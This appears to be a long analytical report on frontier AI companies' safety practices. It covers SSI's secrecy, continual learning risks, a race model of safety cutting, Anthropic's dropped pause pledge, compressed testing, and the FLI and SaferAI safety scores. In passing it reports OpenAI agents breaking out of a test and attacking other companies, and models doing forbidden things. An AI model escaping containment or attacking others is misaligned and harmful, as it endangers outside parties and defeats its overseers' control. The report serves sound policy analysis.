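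Later in the interview he went further, saying he now places more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance". His reason was that people, including most AI researchers, struggle to imagine systems much stronger than today's, so somebody has to show them. This conflicts with the original plan, but he said only that the change "may" affect what SSI does. The July 2026 announcement with Nvidia still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product, and no early release has followed. An outsider should treat the interview as evidence of what Sutskever thinks and wait for a release before concluding that company policy has changed.

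### A model that keeps learning

The system Sutskever has in mind would also be harder to test than today's models. He compared it to a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager but doesn't know much, and who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would include a period of trial and error. Patel added that copies doing different jobs might pool what they had learned, which no human workforce can do.

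Most current models have fixed weights once training ends. A document supplied by a user affects the conversation but not the underlying model, so testers can examine the version that customers will get. A model that updates its weights in use starts to differ from the tested version on its first day. It could pass a safety test for dangerous virology knowledge because it has none, then learn virology during six months of use in a biology laboratory. It might also lose some of its restraint while learning something harmless, or a user might deliberately train it to behave badly.

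Suppose a company deploys 1,000 copies of a model, and each has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance per week of becoming dangerous. The test before release was accurate, so none is dangerous at the start. After ten weeks, the chance that at least one has become dangerous is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 percent.

Random checks would be slow to catch a dangerous copy. If the company tests 50 of the 1,000 copies each week with a perfect test, a dangerous copy has a 60 percent chance (0.95^10) of escaping detection for at least ten weeks. A serious program of repeated testing would need more than random checks.

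- Tests of learning speed before release. Testers could give a copy two weeks with virology papers and a patient tutor, then measure what it can do.
- Retesting based on how much a copy has learned. A fast learner could change a great deal between the scheduled tests in METR's template.
- Frozen test copies. If the model can learn from the test itself, testers should examine a duplicate and delete it afterward, using fresh questions each time.
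- A test before copies pool their knowledge. One might know how to grow a virus and another how to evade controls on laboratory supplies, and neither would be alarming alone.
- Saved earlier versions and someone with the authority to restore them, even if customers lose months of useful learning.
- Access to customers' copies. A hospital's copy may have absorbed patients' records, so the contract has to settle in advance who can inspect it.

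Continual learning could also improve safety, since a model might learn from one mistake not to repeat it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports speculation that SSI has found a way to update a model's weights during use without the loss of knowledge or restraint that spoiled earlier attempts. SSI hasn't confirmed this, and the rumored launch that the article covered didn't happen.

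### Reading the clues

SSI has released no model or paper, so people judge it by its money, staff and backers. These are better evidence of its resources than of its safety research.

| Clue | What it makes more likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About $8 billion raised | SSI can pay for years of research | How much it spends on alignment |
| About 50 employees | It does little product work | How many people study or test for dangers |
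| Ten times the computing power within a year | It will train much larger models | Whether its safeguards are ready for them |
| Nvidia's "rare access" to its research | Something there impressed a technical company | Whether Nvidia examined safety at all |
| Investors' hints about a launch | Some backers expected a launch, or wanted one | Whether a finished model exists |

Nvidia had reasons to invest in SSI besides the quality of its research, although its investment looks like the strongest endorsement because it saw that research first. According to 余, SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, so the deal won a prominent customer from a competitor. Globes expects SSI to repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* cites a single source for an earlier investment in April 2025, so Nvidia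 may also have had a stake to protect. The deal could have made sense for Nvidia even if SSI's research was only moderately promising and its safety work was poor.

Globes also reports an estimate that some investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a product. The report names no source, so it is weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on SSI's claim to be insulated from commercial pressure.

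SSI's silence is harder to interpret. Missing evidence counts against a company only if a good company would probably have produced some. Suppose you begin by thinking it equally likely that a company's alignment research is strong or weak. If the company sells models, perhaps 10 percent of those with strong research would publish nothing for two and a half years, compared with 60 percent of those with weak research. After such a silence, the probability that this company's research is strong falls from 50 percent to 14:

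(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

SSI chose secrecy at the start, so suppose the probability that it would have stayed silent was 90 percent if its research were strong and 95 percent if it were weak. If you first thought there was a 50 percent chance that the research was strong, its silence should lower your estimate only to 49 percent. The silence is almost no evidence about the quality of the research, but that is no reason to assume the research is good.

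By contrast, a public launch in August would have been easy to see, so the fact that nobody saw one is very good evidence that SSI didn't launch a model publicly. FutureSearch cut its forecast of any announcement in 2026 from 38 percent in August to 8 percent. The missed date is much weaker evidence that SSI has no model internally. Similarly, SSI has reported no safety incidents, but with no users to complain, it would probably have reported none even if some had happened.

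Silence about safety procedures is more suspicious than silence about research, because a company can say who may halt a training run without revealing how its models learn. If a company with sound procedures had a 50 percent chance of keeping them private for two and a half years, and one with poor procedures had a 95 percent chance, that much silence would lower an initial 50 percent estimate that the procedures are sound to 34 percent. An investor or job candidate can reasonably count the lack of a published safety framework against SSI while remaining undecided about its alignment research.

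### What SSI could disclose

The Nvidia deal shows that SSI can let outsiders see its research without making it public. It could give a safety evaluator similar access and let the evaluator publish a short statement on what it examined, for how long, and what it wasn't allowed to see. SSI could also publish several facts itself:

- the number of full-time staff who work on alignment and on dangerous-capability evaluation, and the share of computing power they used last quarter;
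- the name of the person who can stop a training run, and whether anyone can overrule that decision;
- what its internal models may do, such as use the internet, change SSI's code or start experiments without approval;
- whether its strongest model has crossed stated limits for biology, hacking and escaping control, without the scores;
- the number and severity of incidents in which a model did something staff had forbidden.

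The planned expansion makes it more urgent to check whether Safe Superintelligence is keeping its promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities. When it announced the Nvidia deal, the company said in a post quoted by Dina that its research was now "worth scaling", but it gave no evidence that its safety work was ready for ten times the computing power. Before each large increase in computing power, an outside evaluator could confirm that SSI's current model had passed the company's safety tests.

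Publishing some of these facts would help competitors a little. For example, if SSI disclosed that a model had crossed a limit on hacking, competitors would have some idea of how far the company has come. SSI could give the most sensitive answers to an evaluator in confidence and publish only the evaluator's conclusion.

SSI might eventually publish more than this. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) notes that Sutskever has not ruled out publishing safety research while keeping the rest private. It gives a 29 percent chance that SSI's first release will be a paper or demonstration by the end of 2028, and a 38 percent chance that SSI will have released nothing by then.

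## What competition does to safety work

Safe Superintelligence chose to sell nothing partly to stay out of a commercial race, but most young companies can't avoid one. They need customers or new investors soon, and their competitors are larger. How much they neglect safety depends on how much faster that lets them move and how badly they want to beat them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a small mathematical model of this problem two years before OpenAI was founded.

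### A race in four steps

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race. When µ is small, cutting corners matters more.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

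A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, and both know these numbers. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score (capability minus safety) is 0.3, and B can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. B's AI would then have about an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster, but with enmity at 1, B gets nothing if A wins, so it takes the risk. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. B couldn't beat that even with no precautions, so A wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

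When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example falls to 0.5, B prefers to let a fairly careful rival win, so A can choose a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 percent.

The other two cases depend on what the teams know. The formulas below apply when µ is small, and x is the winner's capability.

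| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Only its own capability | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − µn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | Lead / e | 1 − µ / [e(n + 1)] |

The first row is the easiest to derive. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won one race in n anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). With two teams and e = µ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one-half.

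Here is the average chance of disaster when µ = 1. (Some of the figures for lower enmity use the paper's separate formulas for larger µ.)

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

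Extra teams raise the risk in every row, but they can lower it when µ is large and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10 and e = 1, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly what OpenAI's Charter promised to do if a careful rival got close to AGI first.

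The surprising result is that the teams are safest when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that learns its lead is small also learns how much safety it has to give up to keep that lead.

### How well the model fits young companies

The assumption about public knowledge fits quite well, because companies release models that anyone can test and public rankings show who is ahead. SSI is an exception, and in the model its silence about what it has built would reduce the pressure on everyone. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust rivals need to agree to slow down. A company can partly avoid this conflict by letting evaluators publish how good its safeguards are, but not how capable its next model is.

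Enmity between companies is also realistic. Several young companies exist because their founders didn't want to leave powerful AI to their former employers. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, as saying the company is "locked in a race to get there first" because it believes nobody else will act responsibly. A company that believes this about its rivals has a high e, even if its intentions are good.

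The winner-take-all assumption fits much less well. Reflection's Beam was 24 points behind the fifth-best model on the Artificial Analysis index, so Reflection isn't close to winning the race. In the version of the race model where capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the team in second place, so a company this far behind has no effect on the leader. A losing company can still cause a disaster, especially if it publishes its weights. The race model leaves this out because it includes harm only from the winner's AI.

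The model also leaves out bankruptcy. A losing team gets 1 − e and carries on, while a young company that falls behind may run out of money. That should make it take more risks than the formulas predict. Two other omissions should have the opposite effect. Some safety work improves the product, so it doesn't always slow a company down, and governments can punish a company that skips required precautions.

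Finally, the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are. A founder who thinks extreme risks are decades away would choose a low s even without rivals, and an outsider could easily mistake that for the effect of competition.

The percentages in the tables are therefore useless as forecasts, but the model is useful for predicting the direction of effects. A smaller lead, more enmity and (usually) more rivals should all reduce safety. The best place to look for these effects in practice is a company's promise to stop development, which is the most demanding safety promise it can make.

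### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic made that promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that the promise covered deployment as well as development.

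The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others kept going without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

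One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider its reasons included "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation.

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.
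- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

The first and third reasons don't explain the change by themselves, although they sound independent of competition. Ambiguous tests are a reason to build better tests or lower the threshold. If the necessary safeguards are impossible, the old policy clearly required Anthropic to stop. Anthropic needed a further reason not to stop, and it cited its rivals. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the Wall Street Journal oversimplified but wasn't wrong when it attributed the change to competitive pressure.

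In exchange, Anthropic now requires itself to publish a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades its own progress. These requirements make the company more open, but none of them obliges it to delay a model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept a weaker form of the promise to pause in an appendix, which makes the company's duties depend on what its competitors do. The appendix's first two rows concern "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

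| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does |
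| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise closely resembles the race model, in which a team with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. The promise expires as the lead shrinks, which is exactly when the model predicts trouble.

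The second promise is easy to escape because it applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. If each of five competitors had an independent 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all five did would be only 33 percent (0.8^5), so Anthropic would usually be free of the duty. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and it warns that it will often have too little information to tell which situation it is in.

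Other companies wrote such clauses before Anthropic did. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. Google DeepMind's framework, revised in February 2025, says that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

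The Future of Life Institute concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and that some of them had cited competitors' behavior. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its worries. That is a reason to be careful with the institute's letter grades, but it matters less for the claim about pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new wording of each policy.

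The argument for conditional promises is again about marginal risk. When equally dangerous models are already available, an absolute promise puts a company at a disadvantage and does little good, and its leaders will probably break it. But if every company's promise depends on what the others do, they can all become careless without any of them breaking its word. A young company that wants such a clause should at least name the rivals that count and require public notice before using it. OpenAI's version requires public notice but lets OpenAI judge whether the conditions are met.

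### Less time for testing

A company can also save time by testing faster, which outsiders are much less likely to notice than a rewritten policy. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

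The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's staff and outside groups now had days for testing that had once taken months, according to eight people familiar with the work. Some testers had less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

Automation can speed up a multiple-choice test, but it speeds up elicitation less. One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months of testing. A one-week test would have missed them unless the testers had worked about eight times as fast.

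Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and neither proves that OpenAI missed a danger because it hurried. Still, they are consistent with each other, and OpenAI didn't dispute that testing had become shorter. There is much less evidence about young companies. When Thinking Machines described the outside testing of Inkling, it didn't say how long the testers had. That number would be easy to publish and would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

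### Pressures on a young company

A large company that delays a model still has its existing customers, while a young one may have nothing else to sell. The young company also has three more specific problems.

Larger companies hire staff away from young ones. Meta and OpenAI took founders from SSI and Thinking Machines within two years of those companies' launches, and ordinary researchers are easier to hire away than founders. Small safety teams are especially vulnerable to departures. If each member of a six-person team has an independent 25 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that all six stay for the year is about 18 percent. Written procedures therefore matter more at a company with 200 employees than at one with 5,000.

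The second problem is how soon the money runs out. Suppose a company has $2 billion and spends $100 million a month. It can operate for 20 months, but it should start looking for new investors about six months before the end, which leaves 14 months to produce something that will impress them. Three extra months of testing would use up more than a fifth of that time. Even at SSI, which has more money and no product, investors are reportedly getting impatient.

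This pressure also affects what the company works on, because an investor can look up a model's rank on a public index in a minute but would struggle to judge an evaluation of its biological risks. A founder who wants protection from this could ask investors, before signing, to agree to a minimum testing period for every release, which is much harder to ask for when the money has almost run out.

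Third, many young companies, such as Reflection AI, rent their computing power. If a lease requires fixed payments, the company pays for the chips whether or not it uses them. If the rent were $50 million a month, halting all training for two months because a model alarmed its evaluators would mean paying $100 million for chips that may sit idle. Delaying the release of a finished model would waste less rent, since the company can use the same chips to train the next one.

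Renting chips therefore makes it harder to stop training than to stop a release. The company can reduce the problem by planning other uses for the chips during a halt, such as safety experiments on older models, or by negotiating the right to sublet them. Owning a data center wouldn't remove the cost of idle chips, but the company wouldn't owe monthly rent on them.

### The case for being at the frontier

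If competition does this much damage, a safety-minded founder might do better not to compete. Anthropic has the best-developed argument for competing anyway, and a young company that wants to build frontier models for the sake of safety will probably use some version of it.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI will probably arrive whether or not any one organization takes part, because many can build it. He thinks how dangerous it is depends on how they build it. In his view, a careful company can develop methods that others copy, show that caution is compatible with commercial success, and give the public better information about the risks. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

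A second strand concerns research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published two months earlier, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so slowing down to study those risks would have achieved little. He compares studying them in such models to learning human psychology from bacteria. On this view, today's models offer a great deal to study, and a lab that stays far behind the frontier will be studying the wrong models.

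Amodei accepts that the strategy has a drawback, since a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. That weakens the case for being first, because a company in third place might have most of the leader's influence while accelerating its rivals less.

There is some evidence that Anthropic's safety commitments have influenced competitors and lawmakers. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and that the same ideas later shaped laws in California, New York and Europe. But if other companies copied Anthropic's promises, they can also copy its retreat from them. Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow the company closely now ask why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic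 couldn't keep.

The case for founding a frontier lab to study the risks has also become weaker. Anthropic now gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can study its strongest systems without building any. This access depends on the company's consent, and six evaluators can't do the work of a research department. Even so, someone deciding in late 2026 whether to found another frontier lab for this purpose should explain why evaluation from inside an existing one wouldn't be enough.

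### The objection and Anthropic's answers

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that such systems could escape human control and leave too much power in a few hands. The signers say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and they conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

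In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) lists the center's supporting charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include safety researchers, supporters of open models, and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. A coalition this broad can't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, and some signers have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI. The charge about pausing is plainly true, though, and the signers' interests don't affect whether any of the charges are true.

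The deeper objection is that any company that believes in itself can make the frontier argument equally well. If five labs each conclude that they must lead because the others are reckless, all five will hurry. In the race model, this belief raises e, and whichever company leads chooses a lower level of safety. The argument also has no obvious stopping point, because a company can always say that leaving the race would make things worse.

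Amodei had answered similar complaints in October from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's enormous spending on computing power, its use of Claude to speed up AI research, the end of the unilateral pause, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes were necessary for flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

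His main defense was a list of choices that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, put strict filters on biology, delayed its Mythos model, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't think a general pause is feasible or desirable. He proposes laws that would require outside testing and limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself, and he says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following them voluntarily.

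The answers show that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but not that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, which the frontier argument depends on. For that to be true, the gain from better practices across the industry would have to exceed the harm from faster progress, and nobody has measured either one. The case is even weaker for a young company with little influence, because it joins the race as a competitor before it has anything for others to copy.

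### When companies accepted a cost

Competition doesn't always stop a company from slowing down for safety. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies in July 2026, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following month, OpenAI also slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking ability, even though its rivals hadn't agreed to wait.

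OpenAI was therefore able to stop without a treaty, at least briefly. But Axios doesn't report how long the pause lasted, and OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to pause, since its systems had just attacked outside companies. It may be much harder to stop when a test result is worrying but nothing has gone wrong yet, which is the situation safety frameworks exist for.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its models, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The institute's reviewers still describe some of Anthropic's other military work as "questionable". Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, but the refusal did not delay its next model. A company might refuse to loosen limits on the use of its technology and still give in to pressure to build it faster.

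Companies also compete for people who care about safety. Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and the account reflects well on his company, but some well-known examples fit it. Jan Leike joined Anthropic the same month he left OpenAI over its priorities, and John Schulman followed a few months later before moving to Thinking Machines.

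Competition for researchers can also hurt Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said when he resigned that both companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. A visible safety practice may be one of the few things a young company can offer researchers that a larger rival can't beat with higher pay.

Customers probably have a similar effect, but only on the problems they can see. A bank will notice if a model leaks account details, but it probably won't notice whether the supplier spent two weeks or two months testing if the model could help someone make dangerous pathogens.

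### Competition or a change of mind?

When a company weakens a promise, its leaders may be giving in to competition, or they may have honestly concluded that the promise was a mistake. These are hard to tell apart because leaders under competitive pressure have a motive to decide the promise was a mistake. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 people at frontier companies, including Schulman, wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They know their employers well, but they also have a motive to believe this, because it excuses them for continuing their work.

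Which safety promises a company changes can help show whether competition or a new view of the risks led to the change. If leaders come to think that AI is less dangerous than they feared, they should lose interest in easy precautions as well as demanding ones. Competition should mainly weaken the promises that slow a company down. In February 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting but dropped its commitment to pause, which looks more like the effect of competition. The change would also fit a belief that pausing is useless if other companies continue, though that belief is itself about competitors.

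Amodei's change of mind later that year is a better test because it went in the other direction. In September he wrote that he had become convinced in recent months that companies must slow down, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because of the attack by OpenAI's agents. If beliefs alone determined policy, Anthropic should have slowed down. Instead, the one step it committed to taking alone was letting in outside evaluators. The steps that would slow development required coordination with other companies and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken much the same position in June. Both endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that neither offered to go first.

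This is fairly strong evidence that competition was holding Anthropic back, but a leading company may also find it convenient to propose a slowdown that everyone must join, since that could preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and he doubts that the industry should regulate itself. A young company that is still catching up would have good reason to ask how the slowdown would apply to it.

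Testing times could be better evidence of competition's effect on safety work than anyone's statements. Suppose a company published how long it had tested each of its last 20 models, and the median was 9 days when a rival had launched a major model in the previous month and 24 days otherwise. Competition would be the likely explanation, because leaders' beliefs about danger are unlikely to change with their rivals' launch dates. The comparison should cover models of similar importance, because a company may respond to a rival with a minor update that needs less testing.

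Anthropic's appendix offers another way to test whether competition was its real reason for dropping the unilateral pause. The company has promised that if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Slowing down then would make its explanation look honest, but if it kept going with no competitor close behind, it could no longer plausibly blame competition.

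## Scoring maturity, and whether age or mission predicts the score

After looking at a company's mission, tests and staffing separately, an investor or job candidate may want to know how it compares with others overall. The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, cited earlier for its findings on xAI's safety team and broken pause pledges.

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on nine companies. Staff used public material and a 35-question survey, and sorted what they found under 37 indicators in six domains:

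- risk assessment, meaning the tests a company has run on its current models;
- current harms, including safety benchmarks, incidents and military use;
- safety frameworks;
- existential safety, meaning plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities;
- governance and accountability, including protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing.

Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They graded against an absolute standard instead of ranking the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades, so each domain counts for a sixth of the score whether it has four indicators or ten.

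| Company | Founded | Score (out of 4.3) | Grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | F | No |
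| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The institute's written summary says that no company scored above a C- on existential safety, which is true, but the highest grade was a D+.

Small differences in score mean little. xAI scored 0.05 points below a D-, which is worth 0.7. If four experts graded xAI on current harms, a C instead of an F from one of them would have raised the domain average by 0.5 and the overall score by about 0.08, enough for a D-. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

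The experts also found gaps that even the leading companies share. No company had run a trial with human subjects to measure how much its graded flagship model helps people do harm. Almost none had an independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after the model was already widely used inside the company.

### SaferAI's scores for written frameworks

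SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, judges only what companies have promised in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

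A framework gets between 0 and 100 percent on each criterion, and "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

| Company | Founded | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
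| Anthropic | 2021 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 33% |
| G42 | 2018 | 24% |
| Meta | 2004 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 1975 | 18% |
| Amazon | 1994 | 18% |
| xAI | 2023 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 1993 | 16% |
| Magic | 2022 | 11% |
| Naver | 1999 | 10% |
| Cohere | 2019 | 8% |

These scores date from before Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments and before SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard from industries with decades of practice. But a company that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 51 percent, nearly three times the median. The 51 percent figure is probably the most useful number in the study for a young company writing its first framework.

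Governance offers the easiest gains, because the best existing passages would score 75 percent on it, while the median company scores 20 percent. Only Anthropic documents a role like an executive risk officer. GovAI traces that role to the first version of Anthropic's policy, so a company can create one early.

Five companies appear in both rankings, in the same order except that Meta ranks narrowly above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain, although its own experts did the grading.

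xAI's result is lopsided. It came second only to Meta for describing how disasters might happen, but got 5 percent for treating risks. Its framework is thus much better on the dangers than on what the company will do about them.

SaferAI takes each document at face value, so a company that breaks its promises can score higher than it should. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which launched Grok 4 without a model card despite committing to share evaluation results. They add that xAI's draft framework contained capability thresholds for hacking, which Grok 4 exceeded, and that xAI left them out of the final version a month later. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi.

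### Whether older companies score higher

All three companies founded in 2023 got an F on the Future of Life Institute's index, and no other company did. If age had nothing to do with the score, the chance of those three filling the bottom three places would be 1 in 84, or about 1.2 percent. This is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because it is easy to find a striking pattern after seeing the results, whether in the companies' ages, their countries or the number of letters in their names.

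A rank correlation uses the whole order instead of just the bottom three. It runs from −1 to 1, and here 1 would mean that an older company always scores higher. The calculation ranks the nine companies by age and by score, then squares the difference between each company's two ranks. Anthropic is sixth by age and first by score, so its squared difference is 25. In the order of the first table, the squares are 25, 4, 0, 9, 0, 16, 1, 0 and 1, which add up to 56:

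1 − (6 × 56) / (9 × (9² − 1)) ≈ 0.53

The three companies from 2023 share a rank, but correcting for the tie doesn't change the rounded figure. Without Anthropic, the correlation is 0.68.

Neither correlation is significant at the usual 5 percent level. If age and score were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.53 would appear about 15 percent of the time with nine companies, and one at least as far from zero as 0.68 would appear 6 or 7 percent of the time with eight. Dropping Anthropic is also hard to justify, because it fits the pattern worst.

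Earlier editions of the index are a better check, because the companies' order of age hasn't changed.

| Edition | Companies graded | Correlation between age and score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 7 | 0.20 |
| December 2025 | 8 | −0.23 |
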